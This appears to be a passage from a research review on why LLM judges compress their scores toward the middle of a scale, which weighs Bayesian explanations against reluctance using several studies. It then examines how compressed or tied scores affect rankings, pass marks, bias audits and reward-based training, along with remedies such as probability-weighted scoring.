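Poor information can lead a judge to give narrow scores, even if the judge doesn't dislike extremes or copy anyone's habits. Suppose a teacher has to mark an essay after reading only one page. The page seems brilliant, but most essays are ordinary, and an ordinary essay can contain one brilliant page. The most sensible mark is therefore lower than the page alone suggests. For the same reason, the most sensible mark after a dreadful page is higher than that page suggests. The teacher's marks will bunch toward the middle even though each one makes good use of the evidence.

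### Why the best guess lies closer to the average

Write *t* for an item's true quality, *m* for the average quality of all items and *v* for the variance of *t*, which is its average squared distance from *m*. The judge does not see *t*. It sees a signal *x* = *t* + *e*, where *e* is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of *n*. Suppose the judge scores by the rule

*s* = *m* + *w*(*x* − *m*)

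If *w* is 1, the judge takes the signal at face value. If *w* is 0, it gives every item the average. The error of the score is

*s* − *t* = *we* − (1 − *w*)(*t* − *m*)

Because *e* is unrelated to *t*, the average squared error is

*w*²*n* + (1 − *w*)²*v*

The first part comes from trusting a noisy signal, and the second from ignoring real differences between items. The sum is smallest when *wn* = (1 − *w*)*v*, so the best weight is

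*w* = *v* / (*v* + *n*)

When *t* and *e* both follow bell curves, no other rule has a smaller average squared error. *The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the same formula as an example of Bayesian estimation, which combines new evidence with earlier knowledge (the prior). In Bayesian terms, *m* is the prior mean and *v* is the prior variance.

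The table shows the average score that items of each quality receive under the best rule, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a prior mean of 3 and a prior variance of 1.

| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 1 (*w* = 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Noise variance 0.25 (*w* = 0.8) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The calibration slope equals *w*, so it is 0.5 with the noisier signal and 0.8 with the clearer one. Reporting the noisier signal unchanged would raise the slope to 1 but also raise the average squared error from 0.5 to 1.0.

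Whether a middling score is the best guess depends on how errors are penalised. Suppose a judge thinks an essay deserves a 1 with probability 0.55, a 2 with probability 0.25 and a 3 with probability 0.20. The weighted average is 1.65, so the whole number with the smallest expected squared error is 2. But if all wrong marks are penalised equally, the best mark is 1, because it is the most likely to be right. Moving from the most likely mark toward the middle is rational only when large errors matter more than small ones.

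People behave roughly as the formula predicts. Psychologists have known since 1910 that people who estimate magnitudes, such as the length of a line, give answers that lean toward the middle of the range they have seen. *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment* (Xiang, Graeber and colleagues, 2021) used a Bayesian model to connect this leaning with people's confidence, and found that it was stronger when people saw the stimulus for a shorter time. The formula does not describe all human judgement, though. When two objects weigh the same, people judge the smaller one to be heavier, although small things usually weigh less.

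Igor Douven applied this reasoning to Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", in *A Bayesian perspective on Likert scales and central tendency* (2018). *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings* summarises his argument that answers in the middle can be a rational response to uncertainty. An extreme answer needs strong evidence. When an item is ambiguous or people doubt their own judgement, their evidence is weaker, and a moderate answer reflects it accurately. Researchers often treat such answers as indecision or bias.

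### A test for rational caution

A calibration slope below 1 can come from a rational judge with poor information or from a reluctant judge that recognises a 5 but writes 4. An evaluator can tell them apart by grouping items by the judge's score and averaging the true scores in each group. The items that a rational judge scores 4 should have true scores that average 4. If they averaged 4.5, the judge could reduce its errors by raising all its 4s. A reluctant judge fails this test because many of its 4s are really 5s. A judge that gives weak signals too much weight fails in the other direction, and the items it scores 5 may average only 4.

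The calibration slope measures how much the judge's score rises with the true score. The test uses the reverse slope, which measures how much the true score rises with the judge's score. The reverse slope equals the correlation between the two scores, multiplied by the spread of the true scores and divided by the spread of the judge's scores. A rational judge has a reverse slope of 1, so the spread of its scores, as a fraction of the true spread, should equal its correlation with the truth. If that correlation is 0.6, the judge's scores should have 60% of the spread of the true scores.

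Random error in human marks lowers the calibration slope but does not bias the reverse slope, because the errors tend to cancel out among items that the judge scored the same.

Several results from earlier in the report contain enough figures for a rough version of the test.

| Source | Judge and items | Correlation | Spread relative to human scores | Reverse slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall | GPT-4o, research articles | 0.68 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
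| Kucia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, American essays, short prompt | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| Kucia and colleagues | Same, full guidelines | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5, conference papers | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Landesberg | GPT-5, answers to the same prompt | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Qwen 3 Omni, video ratings | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

Only GPT-4o compressed its scores more than its information justified. The other judges' scores also covered a narrow range, but it was still too wide for the little information they had. Spreading their scores further without better information about the items would have increased their squared errors. Something close to this happened when Llama received the full guidelines. The spread of its scores increased, but its correlation hardly changed.

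A judge with a reverse slope near 1 can still be irrational if its scores are too high or too low overall. GPT-5 rated conference papers about 2.5 points too high, so the papers it rated 7 were on average much worse than a 7.

### Do models adjust to worse information?

If models compress their scores because of uncertainty, they should compress them more when the evidence is worse. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested this in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* with nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the distance between the ends of a maze path, and the duration of a conversation. Each prompt also included earlier trials with the model's own answers, from which the model could learn what range to expect.

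In one of the line experiments, Llama 4 Maverick's estimates leaned toward the centre of the range, much as people's do. A fixed habit of giving middling answers would look the same, so the researchers changed the conditions. They blurred the images in two ways, showed the models more earlier trials, told them the range of recent values, or told them that the data were noisy. All five changes should make a rational judge rely more on the prior. For each change, a model gained a point if its fitted reliance on the prior rose or stayed the same, and lost one if it fell. It scored zero if it practically ignored what it was shown.

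The highest possible total over the three tasks was 15. GPT-5 Mini's total was 11.9, Llama 4 Maverick's was 10.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's was 0.7. All nine totals were positive, although Gemini, Mistral and Qwen each moved the wrong way on one task. More accurate models generally had higher totals.

These totals somewhat overstate the case for rational caution. A model gained a point even if its reliance on the prior did not change, and one of the prompts included an explicit instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer. The models were also poor at judging which information to trust. GPT-5 Mini solved the maze task almost perfectly from a written description but much less well from a picture. When it had both, it should have ignored the picture, but the picture still affected its answers.

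Lines and mazes are also simpler than essays. A judge must have some sense of when its evidence is weak to adjust its scores for uncertainty. The small models in the relevance study by Yu and colleagues were almost as confident in their wrong labels as in their right ones, so they probably could not have made this adjustment well.

### The clock drawings reconsidered

The counts for individual scores in the clock-drawing audit suggest that different things happened at the two ends of the scale, although GPT-5's scores overall look like a typical case of central tendency.

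| Human score | Drawings | GPT-5 gave the end score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 34 got a 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 got a 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 26 got a 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 22 got a 5 |

GPT-5 scored most of the remaining drawings at each end one point closer to the middle. It gave a 1 to 57 of the drawings whose true score was 0, and a 4 to 60 of those whose true score was 5.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the compression is "not a perceptual limitation but a systematic scoring tendency". GPT-5 was able to give a 5, since it gave one to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, but it gave 5s less often to drawings that deserved them. They suspect that training on human preferences passed on people's aversion to extreme ratings.

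At the top of the scale, though, GPT-5 seems not to have known what the scorers required for a 5. If it could tell a 5 from a 4 and merely disliked giving 5s, it would still have given more of them to true fives than to true fours. It gave slightly fewer to true fives, a difference small enough to be chance. The drawings it scored 5 had a true average of at most 4.46, so its 5s were if anything a little generous. Its large improvement on fives after seeing example drawings also fits this explanation.

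At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5's errors look more like reluctance to give a 0 than a lack of information. It gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings whose true score was 0 and to 2% of those whose true score was 1, so it could tell many of them apart. If the badness it perceived follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, these percentages put the centres of the curves about 1.7 standard deviations apart. A judge that set its threshold for a 0 halfway between the centres would score about 77 of the 97 zeros correctly and wrongly give a 0 to about 20 of the drawings that deserved a 1. GPT-5 gave a 0 only to drawings that seemed much worse than that threshold, and made 65 errors instead of about 40. Moving the threshold would not help at the top of the scale, where the same calculation puts the two curves almost exactly on top of each other.

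But the audit deliberately used about as many zeros as ones, and the survey contains far fewer zeros than ones. Sato, Niimi and colleagues (2022) report in *Automated Evaluation of Conventional Clock-Drawing Test Using Deep Neural Network* that only 4.1% of participants in the same survey scored 0 or 1 on their first drawing. Zhang and colleagues found just 97 zeros, less than 1%, in a test set made from about a fifth of 63,351 drawings. These figures suggest that ones are at least four times as common as zeros in the survey.

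With 200 zeros and 800 ones, GPT-5's strict line would produce about 146 errors, compared with about 200 for the halfway line and about 138 for the best possible line. The strict line, which looks like reluctance in a balanced sample, would therefore be close to the best policy in the survey itself.

GPT-5's scores may reflect an expectation that unrecognisable clocks are rare, although the prompt gave no frequencies. The scores also changed little when the model was shown five examples of each score, even though this could have suggested that all scores were equally common. The counts fit either a rational expectation that zeros are rare or a bias against giving them. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling the model how common each score is and checking whether its cutoffs between scores change.

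The reference scores are not perfect either. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Deep Learning Neural Networks to Improve Dementia Detection*, explain that the survey's scorers were trained lay people, not clinicians. In each round, the scorers attended a two-hour session and scored 219 practice drawings, and the organisers kept the scorers whose scores agreed well enough with those of two neuropsychology fellows. Some of the confusion between 4 and 5 may therefore come from the scorers.

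Since 2022, the survey has also used a vision model to score drawings. The audit covers rounds from 2011 until after that change, so some of its reference scores may come from the same type of model as the trained one that did best in the audit. That would make GPT-5 look worse in the comparison than it was.

### Chief executives, job applicants and typists

Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini three rating tasks, each with clearer information than the last about what it was rating. If poor information causes compression, the model's scores should become more spread out and more accurate with each task.

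In the first study, GPT-5-mini rated the 2024 performance of each S&P 500 chief executive. The prompt gave only the person's name and company, so the model had no other information beyond its training. On an ordinary scale from "unsatisfactory" (1) to "outstanding" (5), about 60% of the executives got the middle rating, "meets expectations", and the average was 3.41.

That average might be fair, because nobody has defined what to expect of a chief executive. The researchers therefore told GPT-5-mini to score by fifths, from 5 for the best 20% of these executives to 1 for the worst 20%, which makes the correct average 3. GPT-5-mini placed one executive (0.2%) in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the fifth above it. Its average rose to 3.57.

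The researchers also had the model rate three or five executives in one prompt. The ratings varied more, but the average rose again, to about 3.7. Even when the model rated executives in groups of five and the prompt referred to fifths, it gave only 0.8% of them a 1.

Poor information can explain part of this result. A judge that knows little about most executives should rarely be sure enough to put one in the bottom fifth. But it should be just as careful about the top fifth, and its ratings should average 3, the average the prompt implies. If it knew nothing, it should give everyone a 3. Lack of information therefore cannot justify an average of 3.57.

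In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote short job applications for three entry-level posts, with each application written at one of five levels of quality. A separate instance of the model then rated them without being given the intended level. The table shows the fitted rating for an application of middling quality, which should be 3, and the average distance between a rating and the intended level.

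| Scale | Applications per prompt | Rating of a middling application | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 1 | 3.7 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary labels | 5 | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| Fifths | 1 | 3.7 | 0.68 |
| Fifths | 5 | 3.2 | 0.53 |

GPT-5-mini distinguished the levels much better than chance, but with ordinary labels it was lenient with weak applications, mostly giving the worst a 2 or a 3 and the next-worst a 3 or a 4. When it saw five applications together and rated them by fifths, it gave each rating to about a fifth of the applications.

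The intended level is an imperfect measure of quality. One application written to belong in the bottom 20% rambles and admits to little experience, but it is polite and coherent and mentions relevant coursework. Employers probably receive worse ones. If GPT-5-mini rarely writes a terrible application even when asked to, just as it rarely gives a 1, some of its generous ratings were correct.

The third study reused Kusterer and Sliwka's typing experiment and had a clear right answer. GPT-5-mini had to estimate the percentage of images each worker typed correctly over ten pages, but was given the worker's result on only one page. Like the supervisors in the original experiment, it was also told that workers typed 42.5% of the images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 15.5.

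Its ratings followed this line almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the page)

The model gave about 36 to a worker with 3 out of 10 on the page, and about 62 to one with 8 out of 10. The line can also be written as 42.5 + 0.525 × (percentage − 42.5), which is the formula for the best guess with the prior mean from the prompt. Someone who saw only the scores might think the model was avoiding extremes.

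The weight is also about right. The prior variance is 15.5², or 240. If chance alone made a typical worker's result vary from page to page, the noise variance would be 100² × 0.425 × 0.575 / 10, or about 244. The best weight would then be 240 / (240 + 244), or 0.50. This calculation ignores that pages differ in difficulty and that the page is part of the total. Rilke and Sliwka estimated the best line from the workers' true results and found that the model's ratings followed it closely.

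When there was no bonus, the human supervisors' ratings followed a similar line on average, but individual supervisors' ratings were far from it. The result on the page and whether there was a bonus together explained 27% of the variation in the supervisors' ratings and 99% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's. After an adjustment for how misleading each page was, the model's average error was 8.9 points smaller than the supervisors' without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one.

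This shows that a language model can compress its estimates by the right amount, but not that models do so when they mark essays. The prompt supplied the average, the spread and a numerical signal, which made the task close to a statistics exercise, whereas a model marking essays has to work out all three itself.

The rating scale mattered even with these data. With the ordinary labels, GPT-5-mini gave 56.5% of the workers the middle rating, probably because the prompt did not define how far from average a worker had to be to miss or exceed expectations. When told to rate by fifths, the model no longer gave too many middling and high ratings, although it still rated each worker separately. The same instruction had failed with the chief executives, for whom the model had neither a performance figure nor a distribution to compare one with.

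### The missing low grades

A judge with poor information should score weak items higher and strong ones lower, so that the average is right. Many judges only raise the scores of weak items. On the job applications, the fitted line for ordinary labels is above the intended level at every point from 1 to 5.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers to science questions against lists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which claims each one contained. Haiku marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present and 0.1% of the present claims as missing. At these rates, an answer with two of the ten claims scores about 2.8 on average, one with eight about 8.2, and one with all ten about 10.

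No group of answers scores too low, although the calibration slope of about 0.9 looks like mild compression. The average answer contained 5.45 claims, so a rational judge with noisy information would have scored answers with eight or more claims too low. Haiku probably made a more specific mistake. Zhu often put a similar sentence on the same subject in place of a missing claim, and Haiku may have accepted some of these sentences as the missing claim.

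Rational caution could still produce lenient scores if the judge expects better items than it gets. With the same variances as before and a noise variance of 1, a judge with a prior mean of 4 gives true 1s an average of 2.5, true 3s an average of 3.5 and true 5s an average of 4.5. These scores would look lenient if the items really average 3. This could explain the generous ratings of job applications on ordinary labels, but not the ratings of chief executives, because a prompt that asks for fifths fixes the average.

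Another reply is that a score that is too low may do more harm than one that is too high. If each point too low does three times as much harm as each point too high, the best score has a 75% chance of being at or above the truth. In the example with a noise variance of 1, this adds about 0.5 to every score. With a noise variance of 0.25, it adds 0.3, because a better-informed judge needs a smaller margin.

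The typing study counts against this second reply. With evidence as weak as one page out of ten, the same preference for generous errors would have added about 7 points to each worker's rating. GPT-5-mini added almost nothing, even when told that the rating would determine the worker's pay. If it has such a preference, a clear numerical target removes it.

The learned habits of human appraisals, the explanation Rilke and Sliwka favour, are therefore a more likely reason for the missing low grades among the chief executives. Poor information also cannot explain the opposite error of marking too low. The five open models tested by Kucia and colleagues marked student essays too low on average in every collection, but a rational judge with the right expectations would mark too high about as much as too low.

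## What compressed scores do to rankings, cut-offs and training

The harm from compressed scores depends on what people use them for. Suppose five essays deserve scores from 1 to 5, and a judge compresses them by the rule

score = 3 + 0.4 × (true score − 3)

Most prompts ask for whole numbers, so the last row of the table shows the scores after rounding.

| True score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
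| Compressed score | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Rounded score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

### Rankings

The compressed scores put the essays in the right order, so compression doesn't affect the ranking unless the judge rounds. Rounding gives all three middle essays a 3, so three of the ten possible pairs become ties.

A finer scale prevents ties only if the judge uses the extra values. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score on 99 levels instead of 9, its most likely scores tied for 20% of pairs, up from 17%. The probability-weighted averages, rounded to the nearest of the 99 levels, tied for 3%. In those pairs, the unrounded averages were higher for the better answer just 53% of the time, so rounding removed almost no useful information.

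Random error puts essays in the wrong order more often when their scores are close together. Suppose each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The judge would put two neighbouring essays in the wrong order about 4% of the time if their scores were one point apart, and about 24% of the time if the gap were 0.4 points. This assumes that the error enters after the compression, as when a program draws the score at random. If the error is already in the judge's estimate before compression, it shrinks along with the gap and the figure stays at about 4%.

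Uneven compression can reverse a ranking of systems even when no two answers swap order. Suppose a judge scores every answer correctly, except that it gives a 4 to those that deserve a 5. System A's three answers deserve 2, 5 and 5, an average of 4.0, and system B's deserve 3, 4 and 4, an average of 3.67. The judge's averages are 3.33 for A and 3.67 for B, so it ranks the worse system first. The close agreement between human and automatic rankings of search systems suggests such reversals are uncommon there, but they are more likely when the best system leads because of a few outstanding answers.

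### Cut-offs

If the pass mark is 4, two of the five essays deserve to pass. The judge passes one of them if its scores are rounded and neither if they are not. With a pass mark of 2, four essays deserve to pass and the judge passes all five. A judge that compresses its scores toward the middle therefore passes too few items when the pass mark is high and too many when it is low. This may partly explain why GPT-OSS-120B passed more of the office work than the workers did in Lyu and Thompson's audit, where the pass mark was below the score a typical response deserved.

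An evaluator who knows the compression rule can adjust the pass mark to match. A true score of 4 becomes 3.4, so a pass mark of 3.4 passes the two essays that should pass. No pass mark does this once the scores are rounded, because a pass mark of 3 passes four essays and a pass mark of 4 passes only one.

A judge that is too harsh or too lenient overall also misplaces the cut-off. A correlation doesn't show this, because it stays the same when a judge adds the same amount to every score. Sunkavalli's judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point scale, yet their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. At one cut-off, the worst rate of false fails was 56%. Adjusting the scores to a common standard reduced it to 10%, so most of those false fails came from the overall level of the scores. The false alarms in Zhang and colleagues' clock-drawing audit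 also came from scores that were too low for the cut-off.

### Differences between systems

Compression also shrinks the gap between two systems' average scores. If one system's answers deserve an average of 3.5 and another's 2.5, the judge in the example gives them averages 0.4 points apart. Whether this makes the gap harder to detect depends on the variation in the scores, because a statistical test compares the gap with that variation. If the variation also shrinks to 0.4 of its size, the test result is the same. If it does not shrink, the evaluator needs about six times as many answers (1/0.4²) to detect the gap equally well.

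*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots reinforce users' one-sided emotional attachment to them, shows that switching judges can leave a ranking almost intact while changing the differences between scores. Two LLM judges scored the same replies, and the second rarely gave a 0, the score for a reply that keeps a proper boundary. They ranked the chatbots almost identically (rank correlation 0.98), but the highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest under the first judge and 2.4 times under the second. Of 160 comparisons between test and control conversations, 128 showed a statistically significant difference under the first judge and 78 under the second.

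The fall in the ratio is weak evidence of compression, because adding a constant to every score also lowers the ratio. The comparison with control conversations is better evidence, because subtracting the control average removes any such constant. Under the first judge, all replies together averaged 0.31 points above the controls (0.60 compared with 0.29). Under the second, they averaged only 0.05 points above (1.26 compared with 1.21).

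LLM judges can also report larger differences than a human does. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on decompiled code, which is source code reconstructed from a finished program, before and after a language model tidied it. Both usually preferred the tidied version, but the judge reported a gap 2.8 times as large, mainly because the two disagreed about how bad the untidied code was. The test had only 20 pairs and one rater, so it can't show which of them was right, but it does show that raters can rank versions similarly and still disagree widely about the size of the gap.

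### Agreement statistics

Evaluators often report how many of a judge's scores are within one point of the human score. This measure makes a judge that stays near the middle look more accurate than it is. All five rounded scores in the example are within one point, although only one is exactly right. The unrounded scores contain more information but do worse on this measure, because 2.2 and 3.8 are each 1.2 points from the human scores.

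On a five-point scale, a judge that gave every essay a 3 without reading it would be within one point of three of the five possible scores. It would do better on a typical collection, where few essays deserve a 1 or a 5. If 5% of essays deserve a 1, 20% a 2, 50% a 3, 20% a 4 and 5% a 5, it would be within one point 90% of the time.

Scores can correlate highly with the true scores and still fail at the ends of the scale, which matter most when someone awards a prize or decides which patients to see first. The rounded scores in the example have a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores and correctly identify the best and worst essays. Another judge might score the same essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Those scores have a higher correlation, 0.97, but the top two essays are tied, so the scores don't identify a winner.

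Landesberg tested how much this matters when a program has to choose the best of several replies. For each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 scored four replies and the program chose the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The scores correlated at 0.47 overall with the reference labels, but the program found the best reply only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. It gained 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

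The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts received better replies than others from every model, and GPT-5's scores reflected that. Choosing between replies to the same prompt required telling them apart, but GPT-5 gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs. Adding a deliberately bad reply to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making GPT-5 any better at telling the other four apart.

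Landesberg also stretched the scores of five judges to match the reference labels while preserving their order. This increased the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the gain from selection (−0.3 percentage points). Stretching can correct a compressed scale, but it cannot separate tied scores or correct a wrong order. Better discrimination between replies did improve selection. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.70 among replies to the same prompt, and selecting replies by those scores achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

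### Training on a judge's scores

Developers also use LLM judges to train models on tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a trip. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of replies to the same request and the judge's scores serve as rewards. Training then makes each reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

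The table treats the five essays as a group of replies.

| True score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from true scores | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Advantage from compressed scores | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Advantage from rounded scores | −1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

When training divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, compression alone has no effect, because both shrink by the same factor. Rounding the compressed scores can give a better and a worse reply the same score, and the model then no longer learns which is better. If every reply in a group got a 3, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group.

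Some developers combine the judge's score with another reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers models that write plans for another program to carry out, with one reward for the plan's quality and another for whether the plan works. The paper proves that if the judge gives every plan in a group the same quality score, that score doesn't affect how the plans are ranked. The model then learns only which plans work.

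Near-ties can do more harm than ties. Suppose five replies are equally good, and the judge gives four of them a 3 and the other, by chance, a 4. The mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the reply scored 4 has an advantage of 2.0, and training would strongly reinforce a random error. That advantage is larger than the one the best reply in the table gets from its true score.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) derives the general result that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when the noise is large compared with the real differences between replies. Leaving out the division improved training when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference in mathematics, where each answer was either right or wrong. Without the division, however, compression no longer cancels out. In the five-item example, each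 advantage would be 0.4 times as large as with the true scores, so the model would learn more slowly unless the developer increased the training step size.

#### How common are tied rewards?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, counted ties while training two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. The models wrote eight replies to each question. A judge checked each reply against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met.

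When the judge considered each criterion separately and answered true or false, 26 to 38% of the pairs within a group had equal rewards. In 3 to 8% of groups, all eight rewards were equal. When the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, checked all the criteria for a scientific answer at once, 57 to 64% of pairs tied, and all eight rewards were equal in a quarter to a third of groups. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was much less affected.

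Fewer ties did not always lead to better models. Qwen2.5-3B produced more ties when it gave its verdict before its explanation, but the models trained on its verdict-first rewards scored higher in all eight comparisons. In one medical set-up, GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without explanations. It tied 69% of pairs, and 39% of groups provided no training signal. The trained model still did about as well on both medical tests as one trained with a judge that explained first and tied 35% of pairs. Many of these differences in test scores are no larger than the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that ties help. But the results are a reason not to use the tie rate as the measure of a good reward.

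Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of as true or false reduced ties in all eight set-ups. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the models trained on these scores did better in seven of eight comparisons, but with Qwen2.5-3B they did better in only three. A plausible reason is that the larger judge's finer distinctions reflected real differences in quality more often. When replies deserve the same score, a judge that separates them at random adds only noise.

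#### A case where training stalled

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to plan trips using search and map tools. In one example from training, the judge gave most plans between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Its scores for the same plan varied about as much as its scores for different plans, so the differences between rewards were no larger than the noise.

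The model's plans beat a set of reference plans 16.4% of the time, both before GRPO training and after GRPO with separate scores. Ranking the plans through a tournament of pairwise comparisons instead raised the figure to 41.8%.

The comparison probably overstates the harm from narrow scores. The tournament judge read the model's reasoning and its use of tools, while the GRPO judge saw only the final plan. The final evaluation also considered the reasoning, which favoured the model trained with the tournament judge. The narrow range of scores may also have been partly accurate, because a model's replies become more alike as it improves. On writing tasks, GRPO with separate scores raised the average result from 72.2 to 73.6, compared with 80.3 for the tournament.

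Even a judge that uses both ends of the scale can give the same score to items it could tell apart. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), LLM judges rated descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land. Flash, the stronger of two judges, gave 274 of them a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs tied. When it ranked the descriptions in a group instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied. Flash ranked the descriptions more accurately than the weaker judge, Flash-Lite, but scored them less accurately.

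### When the scale creates apparent bias

Limits and rounding can also mislead someone checking a judge for bias. Suppose the judge in the five-item example takes 0.6 points off any essay signed with a foreign name. The fourth essay falls from 3.4 to 2.8, which still rounds to 3. The fifth falls from 3.8 to 3.2, so its rounded score drops from 4 to 3. An auditor who saw only the rounded scores would conclude that the judge penalises foreign names on the best essay but not on the next best, although it takes the same amount off both.

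The top of the scale can similarly hide a bias. If a judge's estimate of an essay is 5.8 but the highest score is 5, a biased deduction of 0.6 still leaves the score at 5, so the bias seems to disappear for outstanding essays.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) examines this problem in audits that look for interactions, where two attributes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a model might treat older women worse than the separate effects of age and gender would predict. The researchers generated data in which the underlying effects simply added up, then rounded the results to whole numbers on a limited scale. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should have flagged about 5% of these cases, but it flagged significantly more in 19 of 20 settings.

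The paper does not count the extra flags as errors, because the rounded answers do contain interactions. That is right if the auditor cares about the scores people receive. But the flags don't establish that the judge has a special prejudice against one combination of attributes, since the scale alone can produce the pattern.

Survey researchers face the same difficulty. In *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, Yamauchi (2020) studied how mass shootings affect attitudes to gun control. The usual method compares the change in one group's answers with the change in another's. Yamauchi points out that a difference between two answers on an ordered scale is not well defined. A move from 1 to 2 and a move from 4 to 5 are both one point, but they may not be equal changes of opinion.

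In *CoMPASS*, some results reversed because the second judge rarely gave a 0. This raised the scores of control replies most where the first judge had scored them lowest, which was for two Claude models. Under the second judge, both models seemed to reinforce attachment less in the test conversations than in the controls. Preregistering the tests could not prevent this, because every test subtracted the control score. The researchers suspect that the second judge applied an instruction meant for one group of behaviours to all seven, so the shortage of zeros may reflect a misread instruction more than a general tendency to avoid extreme scores.

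The limits of a scoring scale do not explain every apparent bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score changes a judge's own score, and found that scores often fell. This could be because scores near the top of a five-point scale have more room to fall than to rise. But scores that started further from the top also fell, by an average of 0.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.34).

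## Ways to get more discriminating judgements

Sometimes a judge gives tied scores even though its underlying probabilities differ, and an evaluator can use those probabilities to break the tie. Other scores are in a reasonable order but are too high, too low or too close together, and need converting to a human scale. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the other.

### Using all the probabilities

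The probability-weighted average can separate essays that share the same most likely score. If a judge puts a probability of 0.6 on a 3 and 0.4 on a 4, the average is 3.4. If it puts the 0.4 on a 2 instead, the average is 2.6. The judge does no extra work, because it computes these probabilities anyway. Wang and colleagues compared the average with the most likely verdict in 120 cases, and the average was more accurate in 92 of them. When they used the average, judges did better in 30 of 40 cases by answering directly than by first writing out their reasoning. A likely reason is that written reasoning concentrates the probability on one score. Once the model has written that an essay is adequate but unoriginal, nearly all the probability may fall on a 3, so the average barely differs from the most likely score.

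Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, tested the method on 96,800 articles from the UK's 2021 research assessment. GPT-4o-mini scored each article five times from its title and abstract. The assessment's organisers had destroyed the grades of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's scores with the average grade of the department that submitted each one, which is a crude standard but the same for every method.

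Weighting the scores by their token probabilities gave the highest correlation in 24 of 34 fields, including all the health, life and physical science fields. The improvement over the usual prompt was small, and the method was best in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields.

Asking the model to state the probabilities worked much worse. More than half of the replies were identical: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*. Every article that received this answer had the same weighted average, 2.9, so asking for more detail created a large new group of ties. Thelwall and Yang also report that the stated percentages poorly predicted the model's own scores. That comparison is less telling because they counted the option with the highest percentage as the score, so a model that sensibly stated a 60–40 split every time would have failed the test.

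Weighting has practical limits. At the time of the study, ChatGPT's programming interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step, and Gemini's gave none. Weighting also helps less when the model is nearly certain. In one example, the model put 99.7% of the probability on 3*, so the weighted score was 2.997. In another, repeating the same request gave weighted scores between 3.08 and 3.18, so small differences between articles may be noise.

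An evaluator who cannot see the probabilities can estimate them by asking for several scores and averaging. Landesberg tried this on 500 prompts with four replies each. With one score per reply, two or more replies tied for first place on 99% of the prompts. Averaging five scores per reply reduced this to 29%, but the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties evidently did not lead to a better choice. Repeating the scoring only for the top two replies, and only when their scores were close, gave 51.0% correct choices with 7.7 requests per prompt instead of 20.

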